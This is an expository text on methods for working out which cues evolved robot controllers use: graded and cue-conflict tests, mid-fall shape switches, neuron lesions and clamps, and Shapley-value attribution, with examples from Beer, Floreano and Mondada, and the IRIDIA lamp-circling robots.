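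This series alone could not identify the cue, because the objects became both wider and more pointed as $\alpha$ rose. A diamond with sides of 30 is about 42.4 units wide from corner to corner, while the circle is 30 units wide. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the shapes differ only at the four corners, three of which the agent can sense as the object falls. Beer tested all eight combinations of these three corners. A single side corner, left or right, was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing down at it made very little difference. He then varied the width of several kinds of object, including ellipses, wedges and a flat horizontal line. The agent switched from catching to avoiding at an average width of 33.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 between kinds. A line has no roundness to detect, so width is the main cue. The small differences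 between kinds suggest that the agent was also slightly sensitive to how far an object protruded towards it.

The rise in catches at 0.85 corresponds to a width of about 40, and it appeared with the other kinds of object too. Beer traced it to how the agent moves. The agent centres itself under the object, sweeps back and forth beneath it, and catches it if the sideways motion dies out near the middle. This happens on the fourth pass with a circle, but can happen on the third with a shape about 40 units wide. Beer predicted from this that some objects wider than the diamond would also stop the agent, on its second or first pass. He found two further ranges of catching, one from about 48 to 55 units and another that began at about 59.

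The agent's rule is therefore more complex than catching narrow objects and avoiding wide ones. An experimenter who tested only one intermediate shape, at 0.85, would have been wrong about where the boundary lay. Graded tests need small steps and should extend beyond the training values in both directions.

For a class paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick evolved new agents to Beer's earlier specification and tested one in detail. It avoided a circle 42.4 units across and caught a diamond that he had shrunk to 30 units across. Width and shape were opposing cues in these tests, and the agent followed width.

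Fitzpatrick also ran into the problem with removal when he blinded sensors one at a time to find out which mattered. The results were hard to interpret because the agent needed the sensors to approach the object and stay under it as well as to judge its width. He therefore gave one sensor the readings it would have had for the opposite shape, while the other six sensed the real object. This changed the sensor's readings only when the two shapes would have produced different ones. Only two of the seven sensors had a large effect, and which two depended on the side from which the agent met the object. Their periods of activity overlapped for a diamond but had a gap between them for a circle. When Fitzpatrick varied this gap artificially, the agent's response ranged from full attraction to full avoidance. A removal test was consistent with this result. When he removed distance information by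 reducing the sensors to on or off, the agent behaved as before except that it caught objects a little less efficiently.

### Changing the object in mid-fall

Changing a cue at different times can show when it matters. In repeated trials, Beer changed a falling object from a circle to a diamond, or the reverse, making the switch later each time. If the agent settled on a response at one moment, switches before that moment should change the outcome and later ones should not.

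As the switch in the object's shape came later, the outcome changed back and forth several times. For example, the agent still caught a circle that became a diamond at about time 33, when the agent was reversing direction for the second time, but switches slightly earlier or later had more effect. Its response to circles was largely settled only at the final reversal, near time 38. Beer concluded that the agent repeatedly made and unmade its decision, and that it makes little sense to say the agent had decided before it acted.

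Fitzpatrick's agent, by contrast, responded to a new shape only if he introduced the shape early enough. After that, the agent continued its original response even though the object was in full view. The two agents used the same cue for the same task but differed in when the cue could still affect them.

In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark objects that Beer's test treats a decision as something like an irreversible commitment. Clark thinks people can make a firm decision and later change it, even without new information. The objection to the word "decision" is fair, but the test is still useful for finding cues, because the curve shows at which moments a change of shape alters the final outcome. It cannot show that the earlier shape had no influence, since strong new input could override a response already under way. An abrupt change in an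 object is also unfamiliar, whatever the new shape. Swapping the circle for another object of the same width would show how much of the effect is due to the interruption.

### Setting two cues against each other

In a cue-conflict test, two cues that agreed during training call for different actions. In the earlier example of the junction with a sign and a lamp, the robot's camera misreads the sign in 15% of trials. The experimenter places the lamp on the side opposite the one shown on the sign and runs 100 trials. The robot turns towards the lamp in 87 of them. The experimenter doesn't need to define a correct turn, because the aim is to find out which cue the robot follows.

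A different set of 100 trials would give a slightly different count. The Wilson formula gives a range for the underlying rate. With an observed share $\hat p = 0.87$, $n = 100$ trials and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

or about 79% to 92%. The robot clearly follows the lamp more often than the sign. With 17 out of 20 trials, the share would be similar but the interval would run from 64% to 95%.

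The formula assumes that the trials are independent. In a simulator without noise, a controller behaves identically every time it starts from the same position, so 25 repetitions of four starting positions provide only four independent results. The starting position, heading and approach speed should therefore vary. The lamp should also be on the left in half of the trials and on the right in the other half. Otherwise a robot that turned left 87% of the time regardless of the lamp's position could produce the same count as one that responded to the lamp.

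The robot may have made the 13 turns towards the sign because it sometimes reads the sign, or because it follows the lamp and occasionally turns the wrong way. Control trials can separate these possibilities. In some, the lamp and the sign agree, as they usually did in training, and in others only one is present. The table gives the expected results for three controllers that would all follow the lamp in 87% of conflict trials.

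| Trials | Follows the lamp, with 13% wrong turns | Follows the lamp in 85% of trials, the sign in the rest | Follows the lamp if lit, otherwise the sign, with 13% wrong turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict: turns to the lamp | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Agreement: turns to the correct side | 87% | 98% | 87% |
| Lamp alone, sign blank: turns to the lamp | 87% | 93% | 87% |
| Sign alone, lamp off: turns to the correct side | 50% | 55% | 76% |

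The agreement trials identify the controller that sometimes reads the sign, since 100 trials are usually enough to distinguish 98% from 87%. They also show whether the robot can still do its task in the test arena. The trials with the lamp off identify the controller that uses the sign as a backup. Conflict trials cannot identify it, however many are run, because the lamp is always lit. To keep the handling the same, the experimenter should also pick up the lamp and put it back before the control trials.

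Research on image recognition has run into the same limit. A common test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat filled with the texture of a chair. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that this test measures which cue dominates when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network can classify by texture and still carry information about the shape in its intermediate layers. Likewise, a robot that follows the lamp when the lamp and sign conflict at the junction may still use the sign whenever the lamp is off.

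The usual score for these pictures can hide failures because it leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) explains that the score is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Suppose the robot followed the lamp in 26 trials and the sign in 4, and stopped before the junction in the other 70. The same kind of score would be 87% for the lamp, even though the robot failed in most trials. An experimenter should report the number of trials that follow neither cue, and be cautious about the result if there are many.

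The cues also have to be separate. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) criticises the pictures used to test shape against texture because their textures retain colour and pieces of outline, so an answer counted as texture may depend on something else. It also objects that a choice between shape and texture leaves out other cues. With a robot, moving a lamp also moves its reflections and shadows. If the robot follows the lamp when the cues conflict, it may be steering by a bright patch on the wall. Hiding the lamp while keeping the patch visible would separate the two.

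### Testing several controllers

The interval from 79% to 92% applies to one controller. More trials would narrow it, but they would not show whether another evolutionary run would produce the same behaviour. Finding that out requires controllers from separate runs, each with its own conflict and control trials. If five independently evolved controllers all follow the lamp, the share of runs with this outcome could still be as low as 55% at the 95% confidence level, because $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. If ten out of ten follow it, the lower limit rises to about 74%. Five controllers from the same final population do not count as five runs, since they are likely to be close relatives.

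In the gantry experiments, controllers from different runs performed very differently when the task changed, so testing only one would have given a misleading picture of what evolution on the gantry produced. The best controller for the small target came from a run that had begun with a much wider target, a strip of white paper 150 cm long. Harvey and colleagues also ran evolution on the small target from the beginning, starting with the same 30 copies of a single individual. High-scoring controllers appeared after 15 generations, but they did much worse than the other run's best when the task changed. The researchers had too few runs to say whether starting with the large target was the reason.

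Beer ran evolution 14 times with minor variations, and seven runs reached an average above 90%. He analysed only the best agent and left open how far his findings would apply to others. Every agent Fitzpatrick evolved for the task relied on width in some way, so the choice of cue seems fairly general, although the timing of the response differs between agents.

Each controller's results should be reported separately. If five controllers always follow the lamp and five always follow the sign, the pooled result is 50%, the same as for ten controllers that ignored both cues.

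## Disabling parts of the controller

A lesion, also called an ablation, disables one part of the controller, such as a neuron, a sensor or a connection, so that the experimenter can observe what the robot can no longer do. Lesions are useful when a robot times its actions by some internal activity, because the experimenter cannot remove elapsed time from the arena, and changing the surroundings may never separate that cue from the others. For cues that the robot senses, lesions also help to trace the route from sensor to motors.

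### What recordings can show

The usual first step is to record every neuron while the robot does its task and compare the recordings with the cues on the list. A neuron whose activity follows a cue is a candidate, but the controller may not use that activity. For example, a neuron with a strong connection from the light sensor and no outgoing connections would track the brightness perfectly but influence nothing. Evolution can leave such a neuron in place because it does not lower the score.

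In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin built a network of ten neurons with traps of this kind. The network's performance was the activity of neuron 10. Neuron 9 had no effect on performance, but its activity correlated with performance, so a ranking by correlation wrongly placed neuron 9 high. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a camera image that seem to matter to a trained policy, call for similar caution.

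Information measures can detect dependences that a simple correlation misses. One of them, transfer entropy, estimates how much the past of a signal $X$ improves a prediction of the next value of another signal $Y$, beyond what $Y$'s own past provides. Moioli, Vargas and Husbands, in *Synchronisation effects on the behavioural performance and information dynamics*, applied it to a simulated robot that had evolved to catch circles and avoid squares. The formula is

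$$TE(X \to Y) = \sum p(y_{t+1}, x_t^m, y_t^n)\,\log \frac{p(y_{t+1}\mid y_t^n, x_t^m)}{p(y_{t+1}\mid y_t^n)}$$

where $x_t^m$ stands for the last $m$ values of $X$ and $y_t^n$ for the last $n$ values of $Y$. Short recordings can make the estimate inaccurate, so Moioli and colleagues also calculated it with the values of $X$ in shuffled order and subtracted the result.

Transfer entropy has a direction, but it does not measure the effect of one neuron on another. Suppose a flickering lamp drives neuron A immediately and neuron B one step later, and A and B are not connected. A's activity predicts B's next activity, so the transfer entropy from A to B is high, yet disabling A would not change B. Transfer entropy can also miss a real effect. A neuron with constant activity has zero transfer entropy to every other neuron, but it may supply the steady input that keeps the robot driving straight.

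### Ways to disable a neuron

Setting a neuron's activity to zero is the simplest lesion, but it can remove more than the experimenter intends. Suppose a neuron's activity varies between 0.7 and 0.9 with the brightness of a lamp, and the neuron connects to a motor neuron with a weight of 2. The motor neuron receives a steady input of about 1.6, which the lamp changes by at most 0.2 in either direction. Setting the first neuron to zero removes both the steady input and the lamp's effect. If the robot now drives in circles, the missing steady input is the likely cause, so the experimenter has learned little about whether the robot relies on the lamp.

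Clamping the neuron to its average of 0.8 keeps the steady input and removes only the variation. This is a better test of whether the neuron's signal matters, though the average can be a value the neuron never takes. A neuron that always outputs either 0 or 1 might average 0.5, and clamping it there would give the neurons it connects to an input they never received during evolution.

An experimenter can also replay the neuron's activity from another trial. For example, activity recorded with the lamp on the left could replace the neuron's activity in a trial with the lamp on the right, while the rest of the controller works as usual. If the neuron carries the lamp's position to the motors, the robot should turn left. As in a cue-conflict test, a predictable wrong turn is better evidence than a general failure. But like replayed sensor readings, the replayed activity does not respond to the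 robot's movements. Fitzpatrick avoided this problem by giving one of his agent's sensors readings for the opposite shape that depended on where the agent was at that moment.

| Lesion | Question it answers | Main artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Does the controller need this neuron at all? | Also removes steady input to other neurons |
| Clamp to the average | Does it matter that the neuron's activity varies? | The average may be a value that never occurs |
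| Clamp high or low | Does the neuron switch between behaviours? | The neuron's activity is wrong for the situation much of the time |
| Replay from another trial | Does the neuron carry the cue that differed between the trials? | The replay gets out of step with the robot's movements |

Motor neurons need separate treatment because disabling one stops a wheel, which hides anything else the neuron does. In a recurrent network, a motor neuron may also send signals back to other neurons. Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin therefore disconnected the output neurons from the rest of the network but left the outputs themselves working.

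### The robot that returned to its charger

There are recordings, behavioural tests and some lesions for the Khepera robot that returned to a charger under a lamp. Floreano and Mondada describe its network in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*. Twelve sensor inputs feed five hidden neurons with recurrent connections, which drive two motor neurons. The researchers took the best controller of the last generation, fitted the robot with a helmet that located it by laser, and recorded its position and all its neurons every 380 milliseconds.

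The activity of one hidden neuron, v_h4, stayed low for most of a run, apart from brief changes after turns. When the battery ran low, the neuron's activity rose until the robot reached the charger. Two other neurons were nearly always active except near walls, so Floreano and Mondada associate them with driving straight and avoiding obstacles.

The recordings also showed that in the dark the robot started to circle widely only when the battery ran low, for its last 18 steps. Until then it still crossed the arena and turned at the walls. Floreano and Mondada conclude that the robot mostly moves by a fixed routine and uses the light to correct its course on the way home. But its paths were more curved in the dark even before the battery ran low, so the light probably affected its steering throughout.

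Another test separated the battery level from the time since the last recharge, which normally carry the same information. The researchers started the robot at each of four points equally far from the charger, once with a full battery and once with the battery at 12%. The robot avoided the charger when the battery was full and drove straight to it when the battery was low. Each run had only just begun, so an internal count of time could hardly have produced the difference, and the robot must have used the battery reading.

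To see what v_h4 responded to, Floreano and Mondada clamped the recurrent signals to their average and measured the neuron's activity once at each of many regularly spaced positions. The activity varied with position, and the pattern was different when the robot faced the lamp than when it faced away. They interpret this activity as an internal map and compare it to that of place cells in a rat's hippocampus, which fire when the rat is in a particular place. A simpler explanation may be that the pattern reflects how the light and distance readings vary with position and heading, since v_h4 depends only on the current sensor readings when the recurrent signals are held constant. Moving the lamp and repeating the measurements would show how much of the pattern moves with the lamp.

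With the clamp on, the activity of v_h4 was also nearly the same at both battery levels, although in normal runs it rose as the battery ran low. This rise must therefore depend largely on the recurrent signals that the clamp replaced. When the researchers instead disconnected the motors and recorded for a few seconds at each position, all the neurons cycled in ways unrelated to position, heading or battery level. Recording a neuron in a stationary robot may therefore not show what it does when the robot moves.

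Cutting all the recurrent connections left the robot unable to navigate properly, a failure too general to reveal much about homing. Floreano and Mondada do not report disabling v_h4 alone, so their claim that it monitors the battery rests on recordings. Clamping v_h4 at its usual low level while the battery runs down would test the claim directly. If the robot needs the rise in activity to start its return, it should keep roaming until its battery is empty. Clamping the neuron high with a full battery should send the robot to the charger early.

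### Neurons that switch between two behaviours

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, used clamps of this kind. Their simulated agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, with 250 poison items scattered across the whole grid and 30 food items in a 10-by-10 zone in one corner. An agent had 150 steps, and its score was the food it ate minus the poison it ate, divided by 30. It could sense that a nearby cell contained an item, but it had to stand on the item to distinguish food from poison. Some agents also had a sensor that gave their coordinates.

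Successful agents of both types alternated between two behaviours. When exploring, they moved in straight lines and ignored items to either side. When grazing, they turned to inspect nearby items and stayed in a small area. The researchers clamped neurons and found a "command neuron" that switched between these behaviours. Holding this neuron active made the agent explore, and holding it silent made the agent graze, wherever the agent was.

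| Average number of steps | No clamp | Clamped active | Clamped silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position sensor: to reach the food zone | 55.7 | 53.5 | 113.8 |
| No position sensor: to return after leaving it | 24.2 | 93.7 | 15.2 |
| Position sensor: to reach the food zone | 45.4 | 44.0 | 105.2 |
| Position sensor: to return after leaving it | 13.5 | 53.5 | 12.5 |

General damage to the network is unlikely to explain these results. Agents with the neuron clamped active found the food zone slightly faster than normal but took about four times as long to return after leaving it. Agents with the neuron clamped silent took about twice as long to find the zone but returned slightly faster than normal.

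The clamps identified the neuron but not the cue that controlled it. Recordings looked similar in both types of agent, with the command neuron mostly active outside the food zone and silent inside it. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then moved the food to the middle of the northern wall. In the agents with a position sensor, the neuron still fell silent in the old corner, and the score dropped almost to zero. In the agents without one, the region of silence moved with the food, and the agents performed well. The agents with the sensor relied on position, and the others relied on how recently they had eaten.

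In the agents without a position sensor, eating silenced the command neuron, which fired again after a variable delay averaging just under five steps. The researchers tested this account by replacing the neuron's activity with a simple random rule while the rest of the network ran as usual. Under the rule, the neuron fell silent after each meal and then, at each step, became active again with probability $p$ if the agent sensed a wall and $q$ if it did not. The best version, with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$, scored 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. This is better evidence than a lesion alone because it shows that remembering the last meal and sensing walls are enough to produce most of the agent's performance.

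Pasemann, Hülse and Zahedi (2003) also moved from lesions to reconstruction in *Evolved Neurodynamics for Robot Control*. Earlier lesion experiments had suggested that Khepera robots got out of sharp corners through hysteresis, meaning that a turn continues for a while after the sensor readings that started it have changed. The researchers then evolved controllers with only two inputs and two motor neurons. In all the successful controllers, each motor neuron excited itself and inhibited the other, which produces hysteresis.

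The food-and-poison agents also depended on a cue that few designers would have listed, the irregular input from their surroundings, including the scattered poison. The delay before the command neuron became active again relied on this input. When the researchers removed all the poison, the neuron's activity no longer followed the time since the last meal properly and performance fell by 10%, although nothing harmful remained on the grid.

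In one agent without a position sensor, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped each interneuron (a neuron that is neither an input nor an output) to its average, one at a time. Only the command neuron had a significant effect on the score. Although the agent could do without any one of the other interneurons, its memory depended on a variable delay produced by their combined activity.

### Crediting two interchangeable sensors

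The problem is easiest to see with two sensors. Suppose a robot has to choose between two sides and either of its light sensors, A or B, is enough for it to choose correctly every time. Without both sensors, it guesses. Write $v(S)$ for its score when only the parts in the set $S$ work. Then

$$v(\{A,B\}) = v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = 1.0, \qquad v(\varnothing) = 0.5$$

Disabling either sensor alone costs nothing, as with the backup cue in the lamp-and-stripe example, but disabling both lowers the score by 0.5.

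The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, offers a way to share out this 0.5. The experimenter starts with every part disabled and restores the parts one at a time in some order. Each part gets credit for the improvement when it comes back, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For $n$ parts, this is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\bigl[v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\bigr]$$

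where $R$ runs through the $n!$ orders and $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in order $R$. Two sensors have only two orders. If A comes back before B, it raises the score from 0.5 to 1.0 and earns 0.5. If B comes back before A, the score is already 1.0 and A earns nothing. The average is

$$\phi_A = \frac{0.5 + 0}{2} = 0.25$$

and B gets the same by symmetry. The two values add up to 0.5, which is the robot's whole advantage over guessing. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, set the worth of a system with every part disabled to zero. Here that means subtracting 0.5 from every score, which leaves the Shapley values unchanged.

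A Shapley value of 0.25 does not reveal that the sensors are interchangeable. If the robot needed both and guessed whenever either was missing, each sensor would earn nothing when restored before the other and 0.5 when restored after it, so both values would again be 0.25. The interaction between the sensors distinguishes the two cases:

$$I = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

| Controller | Cost of disabling A alone | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
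|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Both sensors are necessary | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 |

### Estimating contributions from some of the lesions

A network of 10 neurons has 1,024 combinations of working and disabled neurons, and one of 50 has more than a million billion. Eytan Ruppin's group at Tel-Aviv University developed several methods that need only some of these combinations. In the earliest of them, from *Who Does What?*, each neuron $i$ has a contribution $c_i$, and the predicted performance is

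$$\hat p = f\Bigl(\sum_i m_i c_i\Bigr)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the neuron works and 0 if it is disabled, and $f$ is a curve that never falls as its input rises. The algorithm starts with random contributions and finds the curve that best fits the measured performances. It then keeps the curve fixed while it improves the contributions, and repeats both steps until the error stops shrinking.

For the ten-neuron network with the traps, 64 combinations were enough. Predictions for 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.998 with the actual results. The method also detected the contributions of three neurons that single lesions had missed because the neurons were partly redundant.

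Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin then applied the method to three evolved food-and-poison agents. The command neuron contributed heavily in each. The motor neurons' signals to the rest of the network contributed almost nothing in the agent with a position sensor, but they mattered in the other two, whose memory of eating relied on this feedback.

But the weighted sum cannot represent every controller. Suppose a robot needs at least one of two light sensors, L1 and L2, and at least one of two distance sensors, D1 and D2. It works with L1 and D1 or with L2 and D2, but fails with only L1 and L2 or only D1 and D2. The two working pairs include each of the four sensors once, and so do the two failing pairs, so their contributions add up to the same total. At least one failing pair must therefore have a sum as high as that of some working pair, and a curve that never falls will wrongly predict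 that it does at least as well.

The Shapley value needs no such curve and gives each of these four sensors an equal share. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003) concluded in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* that analysing even simple neuronal systems requires multiple lesions. Ruppin's group then moved towards the Shapley value, and Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) presented the method as multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*. Its main difficulty is the amount of data it needs. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* notes that earlier versions required full, or at least approximate, knowledge of the network's performance.

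When some combinations of disabled parts haven't been tested, a statistical model can estimate the missing results. Kaufman and colleagues did this for the roundworm *C. elegans*, using published results from other researchers who had destroyed sensory neurons with a laser. They had measurements for 31 of the 256 combinations of eight neuron pairs, and their model explained between 65% and 80% of the variation, depending on the chemical the worms were seeking. An experimenter can test any combination in a simulated robot, so there is usually less need for such a model.

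### When a second lesion repairs the first

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple lesions in an evolved network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. They disabled each neuron and connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

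Disabling neuron 0 with all its connections hardly affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". An input neuron, labelled −4, excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Without this inhibition, neuron 0 became so active that the network kept choosing to do nothing. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 as well restored the network's play by removing the input that drove neuron 0.

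Neuron 0 was the most important neuron by Shapley value, and its inhibition of itself was the most important connection. The connection from neuron −4 had a negative value, meaning that the network did better without it on average across all the combinations.

Fakhar and Hilgetag call the results of single lesions biased, which is fair if the aim is to rank parts by their overall importance, but less so if the aim is to find which cue a robot normally relies on. Cutting the connection from neuron −4 made no particular difference in the otherwise intact network. Its negative Shapley value came largely from networks that had already lost the inhibition, which never happens in normal play. A part's average effect across heavily damaged controllers can therefore differ a good deal from how much the working controller relies on it. Fakhar and Hilgetag also note that Shapley values do not reveal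 mechanisms, and they found the mechanism in this network by examining the activity of the few neurons that the analysis had singled out. For a robot, the corresponding next step is to disable the parts that the analysis singles out in the intact controller, separately and together, while changing the cue they seem to carry.

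## Whether robots circling a lamp measure time or light

Researchers at IRIDIA, a laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, evolved robots for a task that seems to require a sense of elapsed time, then recorded and clamped the neurons of two successful controllers. The clamping experiments are good evidence that the robots' decision depends on particular neurons, but they don't show whether those neurons measure time, accumulate a signal from the floor or follow a slow change in the light.

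### A band with or without a gap

A lamp stands at the centre of the arena, and a band on the floor forms a ring around it. In environment A the band has a gap, which the researchers call the way-in zone, and the robot should go through it to the lamp. In environment B the band has no gap, and the robot should turn away and leave. Far from the gap, the two environments look the same from the band. A robot that finds the gap can tell at once that it is in environment A, but it can identify environment B only by circling for a long time without finding a gap.

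Tuci and colleagues began with one simulated Khepera robot, which had to respond with a simple signal. They found that changing the fitness function alone could produce controllers that coped with conditions they had never met during evolution. In a conference paper on the same work, *Evolving the "Feeling" of Time Through Sensory-Motor Coordination*, Tuci, Trianni and Dorigo (2004) attribute the decision solely to the controller's time-dependent structures, which they say are closely tied to how the robot coordinates sensing and movement. On this account, the robot "feels" time through the sensations its own actions produce and has no clock that runs regardless of what it does. It could therefore be using several cues, since floor, light and movement all contribute to those sensations.

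Ampatzis, Tuci and colleagues then tested a two-robot version of the task, both in simulation and in the real world, in *Evolving communicating agents that integrate information over time*. They give the fullest account in *Evolution of Signaling in a Multi-Robot System* (2008), for which they evolved the controllers in simulation and loaded them onto physical robots called s-bots. An s-bot is about 12 cm across and moves on tracks and wheels. *Evolution, Self-organization and Swarm Robotics*, by Trianni, Nolfi and Dorigo, lists its equipment, including eight light sensors around the body, four ground sensors underneath, infrared proximity sensors, microphones and loudspeakers, though an experiment need not use all of these.

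The fitness function had no term favouring the use of sound, but some successful groups evolved to use it, while others succeeded without signals. In the groups that used sound, a robot emits a tone when it has circled long enough, and the other robot leaves the band when it hears the tone.

Some invented numbers make the timing problem concrete. If the band has a radius of $r = 50$ cm and the robot drives at $v = 10$ cm per second, one lap takes

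$$T = \frac{2\pi r}{v} = \frac{314}{10} \approx 31.4 \text{ seconds}$$

A robot that leaves after 20 seconds has covered 64% of the ring. If the gap is narrow and equally likely to be anywhere, the robot will miss it in 36% of trials in environment A. In environment B, leaving early does no harm. Selection therefore favours completing at least one lap before leaving. In the rest of this example, we assume the robot leaves after 40 seconds, or about 1.3 laps.

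Real and simulated robots do not drive perfect circles around the lamp. If they did, the floor, light and proximity readings would be the same in the fortieth second as in the first. A reactive controller would then have no change in the readings to trigger the robot's departure, so the robot would need internal state.

### What the clamps showed

Ampatzis, Tuci and colleagues (2006) published the lesion analysis in supporting material for the same study, *Evolution of Signalling in a Multi-Robot System*. They compared a group that used sound, g2, with a group that did not, g10. They first recorded every neuron of one robot from each group in both environments, looking for a neuron whose activity passed a threshold in environment B just before the robot left, but stayed below it in environment A.

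In g2, neuron N3, which takes input from a floor sensor, fitted this description. Its activity started to rise from zero when the robot began to circle, and fell again if the robot came to the gap. In environment B, the activity kept rising, and the robot left immediately after it passed 0.5. In g10, N5 showed this pattern, with input from several proximity sensors.

The researchers then clamped one neuron at a time to its average over the robot's lifetime and ran 500 evaluations in each environment. With N3 clamped in g2, or N5 clamped in g10, the robots no longer left the band in environment B. They still found the gap in environment A, so the clamps had not damaged their steering in general.

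Clamping N2, the neuron for the second light sensor, did no serious harm. In g2, the neurons for sound input (N9) and sound output (N13) were both essential in environment B, as one would expect if the robots leave when they hear a tone. Ampatzis and colleagues call it surprising that clamping N9 also stopped the robots of g10 from leaving, even though these robots did not need sound to decide.

The robots' behavior was inferred from the pair's average final distance from the lamp, which can hide a mixture of outcomes. If half the robots finished 10 cm from the lamp and half finished 90 cm away, the average would be 50 cm, the same as if all of them had stayed in a band at that radius. Counting how many robots entered the band, stayed in it or left it would remove this doubt.

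### What a clamp on N3 removes

Holding N3 at a fixed value removes both the gradual rise in its activity and any information about the floor that it was passing to the rest of the network. Either loss could keep a robot on the band.

The choice of the average also matters. If N3 rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 while the robot circles, its average is 0.25. Clamping N3 at 0.25 holds it at the value it normally reaches halfway through the wait, so a robot that leaves when N3 passes 0.5 will never leave. This matches the result, but the robot would also stay if another neuron accumulated the total and N3 only passed it to the motors.

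Finer changes to N3 could distinguish these possibilities. The table gives the expected departure times in environment B for the hypothetical robot that normally leaves after 40 seconds. The right-hand column covers the case where N3 responds quickly and follows a slower neuron elsewhere in the network.

| Change to N3 | N3 does the accumulating | N3 follows another neuron |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 s | 40 s |
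| Clamp at its average | Never leaves | Never leaves |
| Clamp above 0.5 | Leaves at once | Leaves at once |
| Reset to 0 after 20 s of circling | 60 s | About 40 s |
| Double its time constant | 80 s | About 40 s |

The two clamps give the same result in both columns. Resetting the neuron or slowing it down gives results that differ between the columns, and either change takes one line of code in a simulator. An intermediate result, such as 50 seconds after a reset, would suggest that the accumulation is spread across several neurons.

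Even if N3 accumulates something, we can't tell what from its label. N3 gets input from a floor sensor, but a neuron in a recurrent network can also get input from other neurons, including those connected to the light sensors. N3's activity falls at the gap, where the floor changes, which is evidence that it responds to the floor, but the light also changes once the robot turns in towards the lamp. If light inhibited N3 and the robot slowly drifted outwards, N3's activity would also rise during circling and fall at the gap. This explanation is less likely, though not excluded, because N3 would have to be extremely sensitive to light to rise from 0 to 0.5 on a small drift. A direct test would be to hold the floor sensor's reading at its value for the band while the robot crosses the gap. If N3's activity still fell, something other than the floor sensor would have to be responsible.

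In g2, the activity of the sound output N13 also rises during circling and passes 0.5 when the robot makes its decision, so N3 may be necessary only for producing the tone. An experimenter could test this by clamping N3 and playing the tone through a loudspeaker. If the robots still left, that would show they need N3 to start the signal but not to respond to it.

### A sound neuron in a group that did not use sound

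In g10, clamping N9 at its average changed the robots' behaviour, so N9's activity must have varied. If N9 had kept one value throughout, holding it at that value could not have changed their behaviour.

Since the robots of g10 did not need sound to leave the band, the part of that variation that mattered probably came from other neurons. N9 would then be working as an ordinary interneuron, despite its connection to a microphone. Selection does not favor reserving a neuron for a sensor that isn't useful, and a neuron that can hold or relay activity may be valuable in a task that requires waiting.

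Clamping N5 and clamping N9 produced the same failure, which weakens the case for N5 as the neuron that measures the wait in g10. In both cases, the robots stayed on the band in environment B and still found the gap in environment A. Only the recording distinguishes N5, because it shows N5's activity passing the threshold at the right moment. But as with N3, N5 could be following accumulation that happens elsewhere in the network. Clamping both neurons together would add little, since either clamp alone already stops the robots from leaving. It would be more useful to reset each neuron halfway through the wait and measure how long this delays the robots' departure.

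It also makes the name "proximity neuron" a poor guide to N5's role. A robot circling on an open band has little for its proximity sensors to detect except the other robot. Encounters with that robot could give it a rough measure of time, or N5 could be accumulating activity from elsewhere, just as N9 seems to have received activity from elsewhere. Running one g10 robot alone would help to distinguish these explanations, because a controller that relied on encounters would then wait much longer before leaving or never leave.

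The harmless clamp on N2 is even weaker evidence about light. Ampatzis and colleagues reasonably conclude that one light sensor is enough for the task. But the other light sensor still works when N2 is clamped, so the result cannot show that the robots do without light. They need it to find the lamp and to move away from it. Clamping all the light inputs for a whole trial would not answer the question about timing either, because the robots would probably never reach the band.

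### How a lamp could serve as a clock

The following explanation is a hypothetical alternative to the published one. Ampatzis and colleagues say that N3 and N5 integrate over time, and they describe the robots' distance from the light during circling as approximately constant. The distance could still drift slightly, which can matter because brightness varies with the inverse square of distance.

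Suppose that the light reading $L$ of a sensor follows the inverse-square law, and that the robot ends each lap 1% closer to the lamp than it began:

$$L = \frac{P}{r^2}, \qquad \frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}} = \frac{1}{0.99^2} \approx 1.020$$

where $P$ is a constant that depends on the lamp. The reading rises by about 2% per lap, and after five laps it is 10.6% higher than at the start. At a radius of 50 cm, a 1% drift is 5 mm per lap. The robot only has to point inwards by an average of 0.09 degrees to produce it, which nobody would notice on a video.

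A controller could use this drift to time its departure without any internal state, because the robot's distance from the lamp would indicate how long it had been circling. If the robot always starts circling at 50 cm, a rule such as "leave when the reading is 2.6% above its value at 50 cm" makes it leave after about 40 seconds. An outward drift would work just as well with the rule reversed.

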